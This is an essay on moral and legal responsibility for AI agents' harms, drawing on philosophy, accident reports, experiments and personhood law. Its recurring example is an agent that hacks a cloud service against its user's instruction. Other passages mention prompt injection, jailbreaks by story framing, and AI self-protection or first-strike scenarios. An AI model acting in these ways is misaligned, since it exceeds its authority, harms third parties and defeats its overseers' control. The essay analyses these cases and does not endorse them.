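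Johnson argues that designers and users both give a computer's behaviour a direction, so computers aren't neutral tools. Designers build them to respond to inputs in certain ways, and users set them to work. When a landmine kills a child years after a battle, the death results from the intentions of its designers and the soldiers who laid it, although none of them intended to kill that child. Johnson says the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns to do it better. In Johnson's view, the designer, the program and the user act together, and the designer and user are taking a risk if they don't know exactly what the program will do.

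On this view, the hack belongs jointly to Alice, her agent and its developer. But List argues that a system's origins don't determine who its actions belong to. Parents help make their children who they are, but an adult child is a separate agent, and his parents normally aren't responsible for what he does.

Developers have much more control over a system than parents have over a child. They can test thousands of versions, keep the one they prefer, and rewrite its values later. This makes a developer look more like the secret manipulator whom Fischer and Ravizza wanted to exclude, and a designed system might have an excuse similar to that of someone acting on implanted desires. The strength of that excuse depends on how much the developer specified. Nobody at the company specified that the system should break into cloud services when the user is asleep. If training sets only broad tendencies,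 it resembles an upbringing, which people don't choose either.

Johnson's argument also depends on a demanding idea of freedom. If responsibility requires choices that nothing determines, it isn't clear that people are ever responsible. On a more modest view, a system chooses if it has several options, could take any of them, and takes one because of its goals. An agent that compares flights and books the cheapest seems to choose in this sense.

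### If a company can deserve blame

Companies are a problem for the view that only beings with feelings can deserve blame. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy at every level. List, who takes the example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, says that nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. He thinks the company itself could have borne it. The company couldn't feel pain, but *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, observes that people resent and denounce corporations as well as fining them.

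List argues that a well-organised company can be responsible because it can judge what it may and may not do, for instance through an ethics committee, and act on that judgement. Outsiders can also challenge it with reasons and get reasons back, which Pettit calls being "conversable". List doesn't infer responsibility just from the sense that someone ought to be responsible. A hurricane can do enormous damage without anyone being much to blame, and the hurricane itself can't sensibly be blamed. If a company can meet the conditions for responsibility, List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't. He even suggests that an organised group is a kind of AI made up of people instead of electronics.

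In 2021, List thought there was still a big gap between pursuing goals, which many AI systems did, and moral agency. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representative, is fit to bear responsibility. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

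The obvious objection to the comparison is that a company can listen to reasons only because the people in it can. List answers that the company's own capacity is what counts, however it comes about. This may be right about reasoning, but blaming a company is also worthwhile because its directors can be ashamed of it and its shareholders feel the loss when it is fined. If everyone left and a server kept running the company's procedures, it is much less clear that there would be anything left to resent. The comparison can also count against blaming companies. List notes that the philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä deny moral responsibility to robots and groups alike.

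### Wrongdoing without blame

Alternatively, one could call a machine's conduct good or evil without holding the machine responsible for it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) count a system as an agent if it reacts to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules that govern those changes. They consider an agent a moral agent if it can do good or evil, whether or not it has free will, mental states or responsibility.

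Floridi and Sanders call an agent good if all its actions respect a threshold, which can be a number, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for exposing strangers' documents is zero, Alice's agent is evil, even though it may have no mind. An engineer could then correct the agent or take it offline without settling whether it deserved blame.

Whether something counts as an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which features an observer chooses to consider. For example, a language model agent that saves notes about a user's preferences seems to her to change its own rules from week to week, but an engineer who looks at the underlying model may find that nothing has changed since the developer last trained it.

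The proposal has had critics ever since. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to identify differences between computers and human moral agents, and asks whether an agent that rewrites its own program could ever free its designer from responsibility. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) also assesses the proposal.

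Véliz objects to how Floridi and Sanders use "accountable". For them, an agent is accountable for a good or evil act if it is the source of the act, and responsible only if it also has the right mental states. She replies that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating them as a proper target of praise or blame. The disagreement is partly about words. An agent that is merely the source of a harm doesn't have to explain it, repair it or bear a sanction for it, so Floridi and Sanders are claiming much less than the word "accountable" suggests. Their proposal is useful in one way, which is that it lets people set standards for an agent's conduct and check whether it meets them while philosophers argue about its mind.

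### Today's agents against the conditions

Knowledge is probably the easiest condition for a language-model agent to meet. A capable one can explain why hacking is illegal and whom it hurts, and Alice's agent had identified the hack as a high-impact step. The knowledge that agents lack is often about the particular situation. Shane Mac's agent mixed up two chats with similar names, and the Atlas agent that sent a resignation letter mistook an attacker's text for its user's wishes. A person who made the same mistakes might have an excuse, or might have been careless.

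Control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense is unusually easy to test in software. A developer can rerun the events of Alice's night as often as it likes, changing one fact each time, whereas nobody can replay a shoplifter's afternoon with an extra guard in the shop. In one version the cloud service might hold medical records, and in another the class might have plenty of places left. If the agent holds back when strangers have more to lose, its process responds to reasons of that kind. A single run is weak evidence, because the same model can act differently on the same input.

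The condition about moral reasons is harder to judge. Some models that refuse a harmful request have agreed to it once the user presented it as part of a story. If a person refused to open a stranger's letters but did it once someone rephrased the request, they wouldn't seem to understand why it was wrong. Such failures are a matter of degree, though, and wording can sway people's moral judgements too. Prompt injection also succeeds less often than it used to, which suggests that agents are getting better at telling which instructions they should follow.

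But good moral reasoning from a language model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same reasoning from a person. Developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of moral argument, and then train them further to give answers people approve of. A model could therefore produce the right sentences without grasping why they are right. Its behavior when nobody has raised a moral question is better evidence, and by that measure Alice's agent did badly.

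It is unclear whether an AI agent can take ownership of how it makes decisions. Children come to see themselves as answerable over years in which other people scold them, forgive them and expect better of them. A model may write "I take full responsibility" because its training made that sentence likely. People also learn to say it before they mean it, but they usually have years in which to come to mean it. An agent without saved notes starts its next task with no memory of the last one.

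### Is retraining a punishment?

Developers retrain models that misbehave and sometimes withdraw them. Engineers use the word "rewards" for the scores that determine how to adjust a model in training. The adjustments change the model's behaviour whether or not it cares about the score.

One way to tell a sanction from a repair is to ask whether the developer would have taken the same step if nobody had done any harm. OpenAI retrained its Atlas agent after finding a weakness during its own testing. It would presumably have done much the same if a real customer had lost a job over a planted email, because either way it would be fixing a defect. With people, the same measure can serve either purpose. Taking away a driver's licence is a sanction if he drove drunk, but not if he has developed epilepsy.

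A sanction also has to leave the offender worse off. Shutting an agent down may prevent it from reaching its goals. Steve Omohundro argues that AI systems will tend to protect themselves to achieve their goals, and Véliz replies that calling this a "drive" is misleading because they feel no pull. Even so, the prospect of shutdown could in principle affect what such a system does. It might deter the agent, or it might lead it to conceal its mistakes. Retraining is a stranger sanction because it can change the goals themselves. An agent retrained to have a firm goal of asking before it does anything drastic is no worse off by its new standards.

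A sanction can punish an organization that feels no pain. A fine leaves a company with less money for its own plans, and some of the people in it mind. An AI agent normally owns nothing and has no members, so a fine would not normally affect it in these ways. If a developer shut down the wrong model by mistake, it might owe its customers an apology, but few people think it would owe the model one. For now, then, retraining and shutdown look like repairs rather than punishments. If people came to believe that a model could suffer, shutting it down might become a real punishment, but the developer would then have to justify it.

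### When an agent says sorry

Imagine that Alice complains the next morning. The agent writes that it is sorry and should have woken her, and that it will do so in future. The next time something similar happens, it does wake her.

The agent has responded to criticism with reasons and changed its behaviour, which is much of what Pettit means by being conversable. But its account of the night may not match the process that led to the hack, a problem IMDA warns about for such text in general. The apology may also mean little if the agent gives in to anyone who complains. Alice could check by complaining about something it had done well. If it apologised for that too, she would know that its apologies don't depend on having done anything wrong.

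*Moral and Criminal Responsibility* also starts from Gary Watson's work, and separates being answerable from being liable. Whether we can call someone to answer depends partly on their capacities at the time we ask, and we must be ready to listen to what they say. If Alice's agent has kept no record of the night, it can write a plausible story about what happened but can't remember it. A saved log would help, though reading a log is closer to investigating an incident than to owning up to it.

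Alice reads the agent's reply to find out what went wrong, so she isn't really listening either, at least not as she would to a human assistant. If it objects that her instructions were unclear, she may rewrite them, but she probably won't feel that she has been unfair to it. The other customers get even less, because they want compensation and the agent has nothing to pay them with. The agent has corrected its behaviour and perhaps explained it, but that falls short of answering for the hack.

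### What the disagreement depends on

Some doubts about blaming AI concern what agents can do, and better agents can remove them. Véliz's remark that reasons don't persuade algorithms was one of these. Her claim that moral understanding requires feeling is different. A zombie by definition feels nothing but behaves just like someone who does, so no test of an agent's conduct could prove her right or wrong. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient, whereas List would say that responsibility doesn't require sentience.

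Sparrow's argument also depends on the premise that blame makes sense only where punishment could hurt. Someone who accepts Watson's distinction need not accept that premise, and can criticise an agent's values while agreeing that there is no point in punishing it. Johnson's argument depends on the premise that the purposes designers put into a system never become the system's own. That gets harder to defend as developers specify less of what their agents do, but their power to rewrite an agent at will still supports her view.

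List's argument depends on whether a company can itself be to blame, apart from the people in it. Anyone who holds an oil company responsible for a spill, but says an AI agent can't be blamed because it has no feelings, has to explain the difference. The natural explanation is that the company is made up of people. But if the blame comes from them, companies are not an example of blame without feeling, and comparing AI to them gives little support for the claim that AI can deserve blame.

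## If the system cannot be blamed, is a person always to blame?

If an AI agent can't answer for what it does, it doesn't follow that the person who gave it access must. That conclusion assumes that somebody is to blame whenever an agent does harm, which people rarely state and few believe about harm in general. A driver who has a heart attack without warning and hits a cyclist has hurt someone, but he has done nothing wrong.

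Alice, in IMDA's story, is a harder case. She told her agent to check with her before any high-impact step, and it hacked a cloud service while she slept. The hack would not have happened without her, but she had more or less forbidden it. The developer can say that it didn't tell the agent to hack anything either.

### Machines that nobody could predict

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn make such cases unavoidable. He started from how people divide responsibility for ordinary objects. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this is fair because responsibility goes to whoever has control. Users learn what an object will do from its instructions, even unwritten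 ones like those for candles, and this knowledge gives them control of it.

A machine that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift system that analyses traffic in an office tower and adjusts itself to cut waiting times. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost to his company. The users of the lift did nothing wrong. The manufacturer can argue that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. In another example, a robot pet learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a small child.

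Matthias thinks it is often impossible for a person to check every decision a machine makes. A control system for sixteen lifts works too fast for a person to follow. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area is used because no specialist is available there, and the machine would be unnecessary if an expert had to be present to check it.

This argument applies only partly to today's agents. Most run on models that stay fixed between updates, so their developers can't say that the product changed on its own after the sale. But nobody can predict from a model's internal numbers what it will do in every situation, and agents encounter websites and emails that their developers never saw.

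The argument's main weakness is that it requires too much foresight for blame. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly does not rule out an error by any one of them. That is true, but blame doesn't usually require such certainty. Someone who fires a rifle into a wood can be blamed for hitting a walker because he knew he might, even though he couldn't predict that he would. Developers of AI agents measure how often their products go wrong, and some publish the figures. They can therefore foresee that an agent with wide access will sometimes do things it wasn't authorized to do, even if they can't foresee a particular hack. Matthias himself accepts that a lift company might be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

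This leaves a smaller gap than the one he described. It covers harms of a kind nobody had reason to expect, and harms from a risk that was reasonable to take.

### Wanting someone to punish

Compensating victims may be easier than finding someone who deserves punishment. Danaher points out in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that insurance, or liability without fault, can compensate victims even if nobody behaved badly. But people who suffer harm often also want a culprit to get what he deserves. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. He also cites the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people tend to set punishments by what an offender deserves, even when they say they favour deterrence.

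In Danaher's view, someone deserves retributive punishment only if they intended the harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. A robot can't meet that standard, and the people who built it often won't. Large teams build such machines, so each person may bear only a small share of any remaining blame. He calls this a retribution gap, in which people look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it.

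A strict believer in deserved punishment could reply that this is no injustice, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries that frustrated people may blame someone who doesn't deserve it, or lose faith in courts that convict nobody.

Companies could also exploit people's wish to blame someone. Danaher cites a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, who found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it acted more independently. In a related study, people held robots more responsible the more human they looked. A manufacturer could therefore make its robots look human so that people blame them for the manufacturer's faults. People may similarly blame an AI agent that has a name and apologises in the first person, whether or not its developer intended this.

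*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) calls the lack of anyone to blame a "culpability gap" and describes three other gaps in responsibility. A gap in moral accountability can arise when a doctor relies on an opaque program and can't explain her diagnosis to a patient. A gap in public accountability can arise when a public authority leaves decisions to a private supplier's software and citizens can't find out why the authority treated them as it did. A gap in active responsibility arises when the people who design or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or aren't able or motivated to do it.

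One of these gaps can occur without the others. After MyCity told business owners they could take their workers' tips, New Yorkers could reasonably demand an explanation from City Hall, whether or not any official deserved blame for the answer. One gap can also make another worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can routinely excuse themselves have less reason to be careful. They add that large bureaucracies gave people such excuses long before AI did.

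### Is there really a gap?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If a harm can be traced to people who are fit to bear responsibility, they are responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit, and there is still no gap.

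This counts against the assumption that every harm has a culprit, but it is less comforting if a company can choose how many harms have none. Suppose a developer could find a product's dangerous behavior by testing it for another month, but releases it early and then says, truthfully, that it didn't know. If ignorance is an excuse, the developer has gained by not testing further. *Mele's Digital Zygote* makes a similar point. Tigard proposes that people respond to a harmful machine by taking measures against its designers or users, or by improving the machine. Fixing a fault afterwards is sensible, but it does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

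*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people hold one another responsible even though they often lack full knowledge and control. A tired nurse only partly controls her attention, and hardly anyone knows all the consequences of what they do. If any such shortfall removed responsibility, people would be responsible for very little. *Find the Gap* also argues for keeping the practice because it helps people become more responsible. For example, a developer who has to answer for an agent's unexpected act has a reason to find out more before the next release.

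The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks that humans and machines act together under human direction, rather than machines acting on their own, and that the real question is which humans are most responsible. The passenger in an automated car decides to go to the supermarket, and either the passenger or the manufacturer watches how the car drives and can change or stop it. Nyholm compares this to a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun while an adult plans the job and gives the orders. The adult is to blame, even though the child does most of the work.

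Critics have replied that a car can't act jointly with its passenger, as two friends do when they go for a walk, and that the passenger is simply using it. On either view, a human is responsible for setting the car off. But both views fit best where someone is supervising. The adult in the bank could have told the child to put down the gun, but Alice was asleep after setting her agent's goal, and the developer's staff presumably learned of the hack after it had happened.

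### Answering without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener claims that the trouble is too much responsibility, not too little. He starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child but isn't to blame. It would still be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and drive off. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to an answer from the driver, who should tell them what happened, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it.

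Kiener proposes that people owe such an answer whenever they cause a harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they did everything that duty required. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the software's mistake and the tyres' poor grip together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Both Carol and Dan owe the victims an answer, and Carol's involvement doesn't cancel Dan's duty to give one.

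On this view, Alice probably owes something to the customers whose documents her agent exposed. She set it to work, and anyone who does that plausibly has a duty to guard against harm to strangers. She should tell the customers and the cloud service what she had asked the agent to do. That wouldn't be an admission of guilt, and it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted a person to blame. Kiener also acknowledges a practical difficulty. If testers, designers, regulators and users all owe an answer, each may wait for the others, or the victims may get many letters that all say the sender did their best.

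A person might also volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener (2025) develops the idea that doing so can create a duty, much as a promise does. A developer could announce that it will answer for whatever its agent does, including things it could not have prevented. But it can't make itself blameworthy this way. Some philosophers have suggested that a military commander could accept blame in advance for anything an autonomous weapon does. But blame implies that someone did wrong, and a commander who chose and used the weapon with proper care has not done wrong, even if they signed a form accepting blame beforehand.

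### Blame for taking the risk

A more direct reply to Matthias is that releasing or using an unpredictable machine can be wrong in itself. Sparrow rejected one version of this reply for weapons, objecting that an officer would sometimes be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Danaher similarly argues that society doesn't treat the makers of other useful devices as reckless just because someone may get hurt.

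Releasing something unpredictable isn't always reckless. If it were, selling a horse would always be reckless. Whether it is depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the machine is good for, and what else the person could have done. Nyholm, who is otherwise sceptical about responsibility gaps, notes that someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment that behaves at random can't excuse himself by saying that it surprised him.

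The person is then to blame for taking the risk, and that blame may be smaller than the harm seems to call for. Suppose two people give the same careless permission to copies of the same agent. One copy does nothing unusual and the other wipes a charity's records. Both people were equally careless, though only one will be blamed. So blaming people for risk-taking only partly closes the retribution gap. The charity's staff will probably feel that a moment's carelessness is too little to account for what they lost.

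### Dogs, children and employees

People already answer for others whom they don't fully control, and these relationships are natural models for AI agents.

The owner of a dog that has bitten before should keep it on a lead even though she can't predict the next bite, because a warning about the general kind of harm is enough. But most people know roughly what dogs do, and users of AI agents have much less experience to go on. A dog owner can also usually see her dog, whereas an agent can act in several accounts at once while its user is out. A dog's temperament stays much the same from one day to the next, but a developer can change how an agent behaves overnight by updating the model.

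Parents apologise for what their children do, explain it and clean up afterwards, often when they aren't at fault. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Trystan Goetze traces this to "moral entanglement", a relationship in which part of a person's identity is bound up with someone or something else. Goetze thinks software developers and the institutions that use their systems are entangled with those systems through their professional roles, and so should explain the systems' decisions, apologise for their mistakes and replace systems they can't explain.

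The comparison with parents suits a developer better than a shopper who has just installed an agent, because parents spend years shaping a child's character and few users shape an agent's at all. Children also eventually take over responsibility from their parents, and there is no sign yet that AI agents will do the same.

An employer picks an employee, gives instructions, gains from the work and can end the arrangement. A bank that runs an agent for its customers does much the same, so this is the closest of the three comparisons for deployers. However, an employee can refuse an improper order, and if he does wrong on his own initiative, he takes much of the blame. Employers often have to pay for harm done by careless staff even when they are not blameworthy. An agent cannot take the employee's share of the blame, and the deployer's share does not automatically grow to replace it.

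### The moral crumple zone

The person nearest to a machine sometimes gets blamed for more than they controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

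One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the startled pilots put the plane into a stall. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them just when the speed readings had become unreliable.

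In the best-known case involving a self-driving car, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car and was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. She was looking down until about a second before the crash. Police found that a television show had been streaming on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages.

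The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it restarted its prediction of her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited another second because Uber had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, and some months earlier had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

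The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works.

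In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez deserved some of the blame. She had one main task, she knew why it mattered, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake or swerve. But Uber chose the software, the delay and the one-person crew, and gave her a job that people are known to do badly. She bore all the blame in the criminal courts, and Elish's idea fits that outcome better than it fits her own conduct.

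### Whom people blame, and what they delegate

Public opinion may tend the same way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was about to do the right thing and the second overrode it and caused the crash, people blamed the second driver more, whether it was human or machine. In other cases both drivers erred, as happened in Tempe, because the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it. People then blamed a machine less than they blamed a human in the same role.

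These were judgements about short written stories, and jurors who hear weeks of evidence might think differently. Still, the results suggest that putting a human in a position to intervene can reduce the blame on the machine, and perhaps on its maker, even if the human rarely does so in time.

Other experiments give a reason to look harder at the person who delegates. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. The main task was to roll a die and report the number, with higher numbers earning more money. About 95% of people reported honestly when they did it themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

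| How people gave instructions | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| No machine, they reported the roll themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote explicit rules for the machine | about 75% |
| They chose examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who set a goal for a machine moved a dial towards profit and left the method to the machine, so they never had to tell it to lie. The researchers also had language models and human helpers carry out written instructions, and the models followed openly dishonest ones much more often than the humans did.

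Only a few coins were at stake, and no particular person lost them, so the exact rates may not carry over to a business. But people usually instruct an AI agent by giving it a goal, and the fewest people stayed honest when they gave instructions that way. A sales manager who tells an agent to hit a target "whatever it takes" can't foresee which customer it will mislead. If he kept the instruction vague because he didn't want to know, his ignorance makes him look worse. Some apparent responsibility gaps probably arise from this kind of deliberate vagueness.

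### How well people supervise agents

Many developers rely on users to approve an agent's steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people who used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and participants had varying control over each stage. Their involvement helped when the plan was good and they could correct the agent as it worked. But they readily trusted wrong plans that looked plausible.

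Records of real use suggest something similar, though they are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many harmful ones were approved. But a person who approves nearly every request can easily approve one without reading it.

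In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among very experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble. That may well be the better way to supervise, but it depends on recognising trouble, which is harder for a shopper watching an agent fill in forms than for these users, who mostly understood software.

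A button that lets the user stop an agent is weak evidence that the user was in control. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the button appears, what information comes with it and how long the user has to decide.

### When giving access is blameworthy

A person deserves blame for giving an agent access if they knew, or should have known, that it might do this kind of harm, could reasonably have avoided the risk, and had no good enough reason to take it. They can be to blame even if they didn't foresee the particular act and the agent wasn't predictable in detail, just as owners can be to blame for what their dogs do.

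What someone should have known depends on who they are. A bank that runs an agent on its customers' accounts can test it, read the technical reports and hire people who understand them. A user mostly has to rely on what the developer says. If the developer says that the agent asks before it buys anything, a user who believes this isn't careless, so Fowler wasn't to blame for the eggs his agent bought. A general warning that agents make mistakes changes this only a little, because users still don't know which mistakes to expect or what to do about them. Willison's complaint about the burden on users applies here too.

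The person must also have had a real alternative. Usually there is one, such as giving the agent a separate account, a spending limit or read-only access. Shane Mac sensibly chose read-only access to his bank. His mistake was to leave the agent able to post in his company's Slack. If the product's designers had made it clear that his agents shared their connections, he was careless, though mainly with his own privacy. If they had hidden this, most of the fault is theirs. An office worker whose boss orders her to use an agent may have no alternative short of losing her job, in which case the boss bears most of the blame for the risk.

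Imposing a risk on other people needs a better reason than taking one yourself. Someone may risk giving an agent access to his own inbox to save an hour a week. Giving it a hospital's patient records to save the same hour is harder to justify, because the patients bear the risk and had no say.

By these standards, Alice may not be to blame for the hack. She gave a clear instruction, and if the product led her to think the agent would obey it, she had little reason to expect a break-in. The developer has less of an excuse, because it was able to test whether the agent followed such instructions when its user was asleep and time was short. If it tested this thoroughly and found nothing, perhaps nobody is to blame. But if Alice gives the agent the same access the following month, neither she nor the developer can say again that they had no idea it might break in.

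## Could the law sue or punish an AI system itself?

In 1840 the captain of an American merchant brig, the *Malek Adhel*, began firing on other ships without the owners' knowledge. Four years later the US Supreme Court held that the government could confiscate the brig anyway, because the law treated the ship itself as the offender.

Courts order companies to pay damages every day, even though a company has no mind to blame. This is a serious problem for the view that only human beings can be accountable. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the leading theory among legal scholars, under which a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. On that theory, a legislature could make an AI agent a legal person with a short statute, without first settling whether an AI can deserve blame. A rival theory treats personhood as a bundle of separate capacities, such as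 owning property or being liable for harm, so something could have a few of them and lack the rest.

The law could let people sue an AI agent. Whether suing would help them depends on what assets a court could take from the agent and whether the lawsuit would change anyone's behavior.

### What makes a company worth suing

A company can pay because it owns things, and when it loses money, people do too. It has officers who receive the claim, instruct lawyers and change how the company works if it loses. A company that did harm in March is still on the public register in October, even if the staff involved have left.

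Holding a company liable depends on human beings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a company's legal responsibility as tied to identifiable people, and *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires directors to be natural persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which argues for keeping the option of AI personhood open, concedes that fines deter companies only through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders.

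A ship is a simpler case. It can't defend itself or reform, but it is valuable, it has to come into port, and somebody wants it back. A repair yard with an unpaid bill can ask a court to arrest the ship and sell it if nobody pays, which helps when the owner is a shell company overseas. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends this as a model for AI agents whose owners nobody can find, because it gives claimants a defendant that a court can always sanction. English judges, however, have moved away from treating the ship as the wrongdoer. In 1998 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, treated a suit against a ship as a suit against its owners, who bear the loss.

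An AI agent has very little of this. Fowler's agent could spend money through his grocery account, but the money was his. The agent had no officers to receive his complaint. A developer can replace an agent overnight with a different model under the same name. If a court ordered the deletion of one copy, the developer could start another within seconds. Arresting a ship puts pressure on its owner because ships are expensive to replace, but a new copy of an agent costs almost nothing.

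A legislature could supply some of what is missing by, for instance, letting agents hold bank accounts or requiring each one to have a registered name and address. Lawyers were discussing such ideas long before people could use AI agents to buy things.

### Trustees, electronic persons and companies without members

In "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who holds and manages property for another person's benefit. One objection was that a trustee must pay for any loss it causes by breaking its duties, and an AI could not. Solum replied that an AI could carry insurance. He also asked whether an AI could claim constitutional rights. He thought there would be very good reason to treat it as a person if it behaved in the right way and scientists found that its inner workings resembled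 those of a human mind.

The best-known political discussion of the idea took place in the European Parliament. In February 2017, the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. This was the last option on a list that began with compulsory insurance.

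In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that no existing kind of legal personality would fit. Robots with the legal status of human beings would acquire human rights. If they instead had the status of companies, they would need people to represent and direct them, and the law could deal with those people. In 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

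Agents now do skilled work that few people expected in 2018, which weakens the letter's point about capability. Its point about companies is less affected because it doesn't depend on how capable the machine is.

Shawn Bayern, another American law professor, thinks an AI system could get most of the benefits of personhood without any new law. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites his 2016 article on the limited liability company, a form of US business whose internal rules come mostly from a private document called an operating agreement. Someone could set up such a company, write an operating agreement that binds it to act on a particular program's output, and then resign as its only member. The program would then control a company that could still own property and make contracts. The US model statute dissolves such a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default rule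 that the operating agreement can override.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has argued that courts would not read the statutes this way, and a judge would have good reason to agree if a memberless company owed many people money. But a person can also remain a member and leave the decisions to the program. That arrangement is much harder to challenge in court, and the company still formally has a human owner.

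### Giving an AI system something to lose

"AI Rights for Human Safety", by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, considers future AI systems that are powerful enough to threaten people and have goals that conflict with human ones. Such a system owns nothing, and people may switch it off whenever they like, so it has little to lose by attacking first. People who realise this have a reason to switch it off before it can attack.

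An example with invented payoffs shows why this is dangerous. Suppose humans and the AI system each get 3 if both leave the other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by leaving each other alone.

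Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. A system with these rights can keep gaining from trade only while it has somebody to trade with. If each round of trade is worth 3 to each side and an attack gains the attacker 5 once, then two rounds of trade are worth 6, which is more than the attack. The rights are meant to protect people, so the argument works even if the AI system feels nothing.

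This approach works only if the system plans well ahead, wants resources, and believes that courts will protect what it owns. It also fails if the system is strong enough to take everything, since it would then have no reason to trade, and the property it had legally acquired would only have helped it win. AI Frontiers raises the same concern and suggests that narrower bans, for example on AI systems holding bank accounts or voting, would address the danger better than a general ban on personhood.

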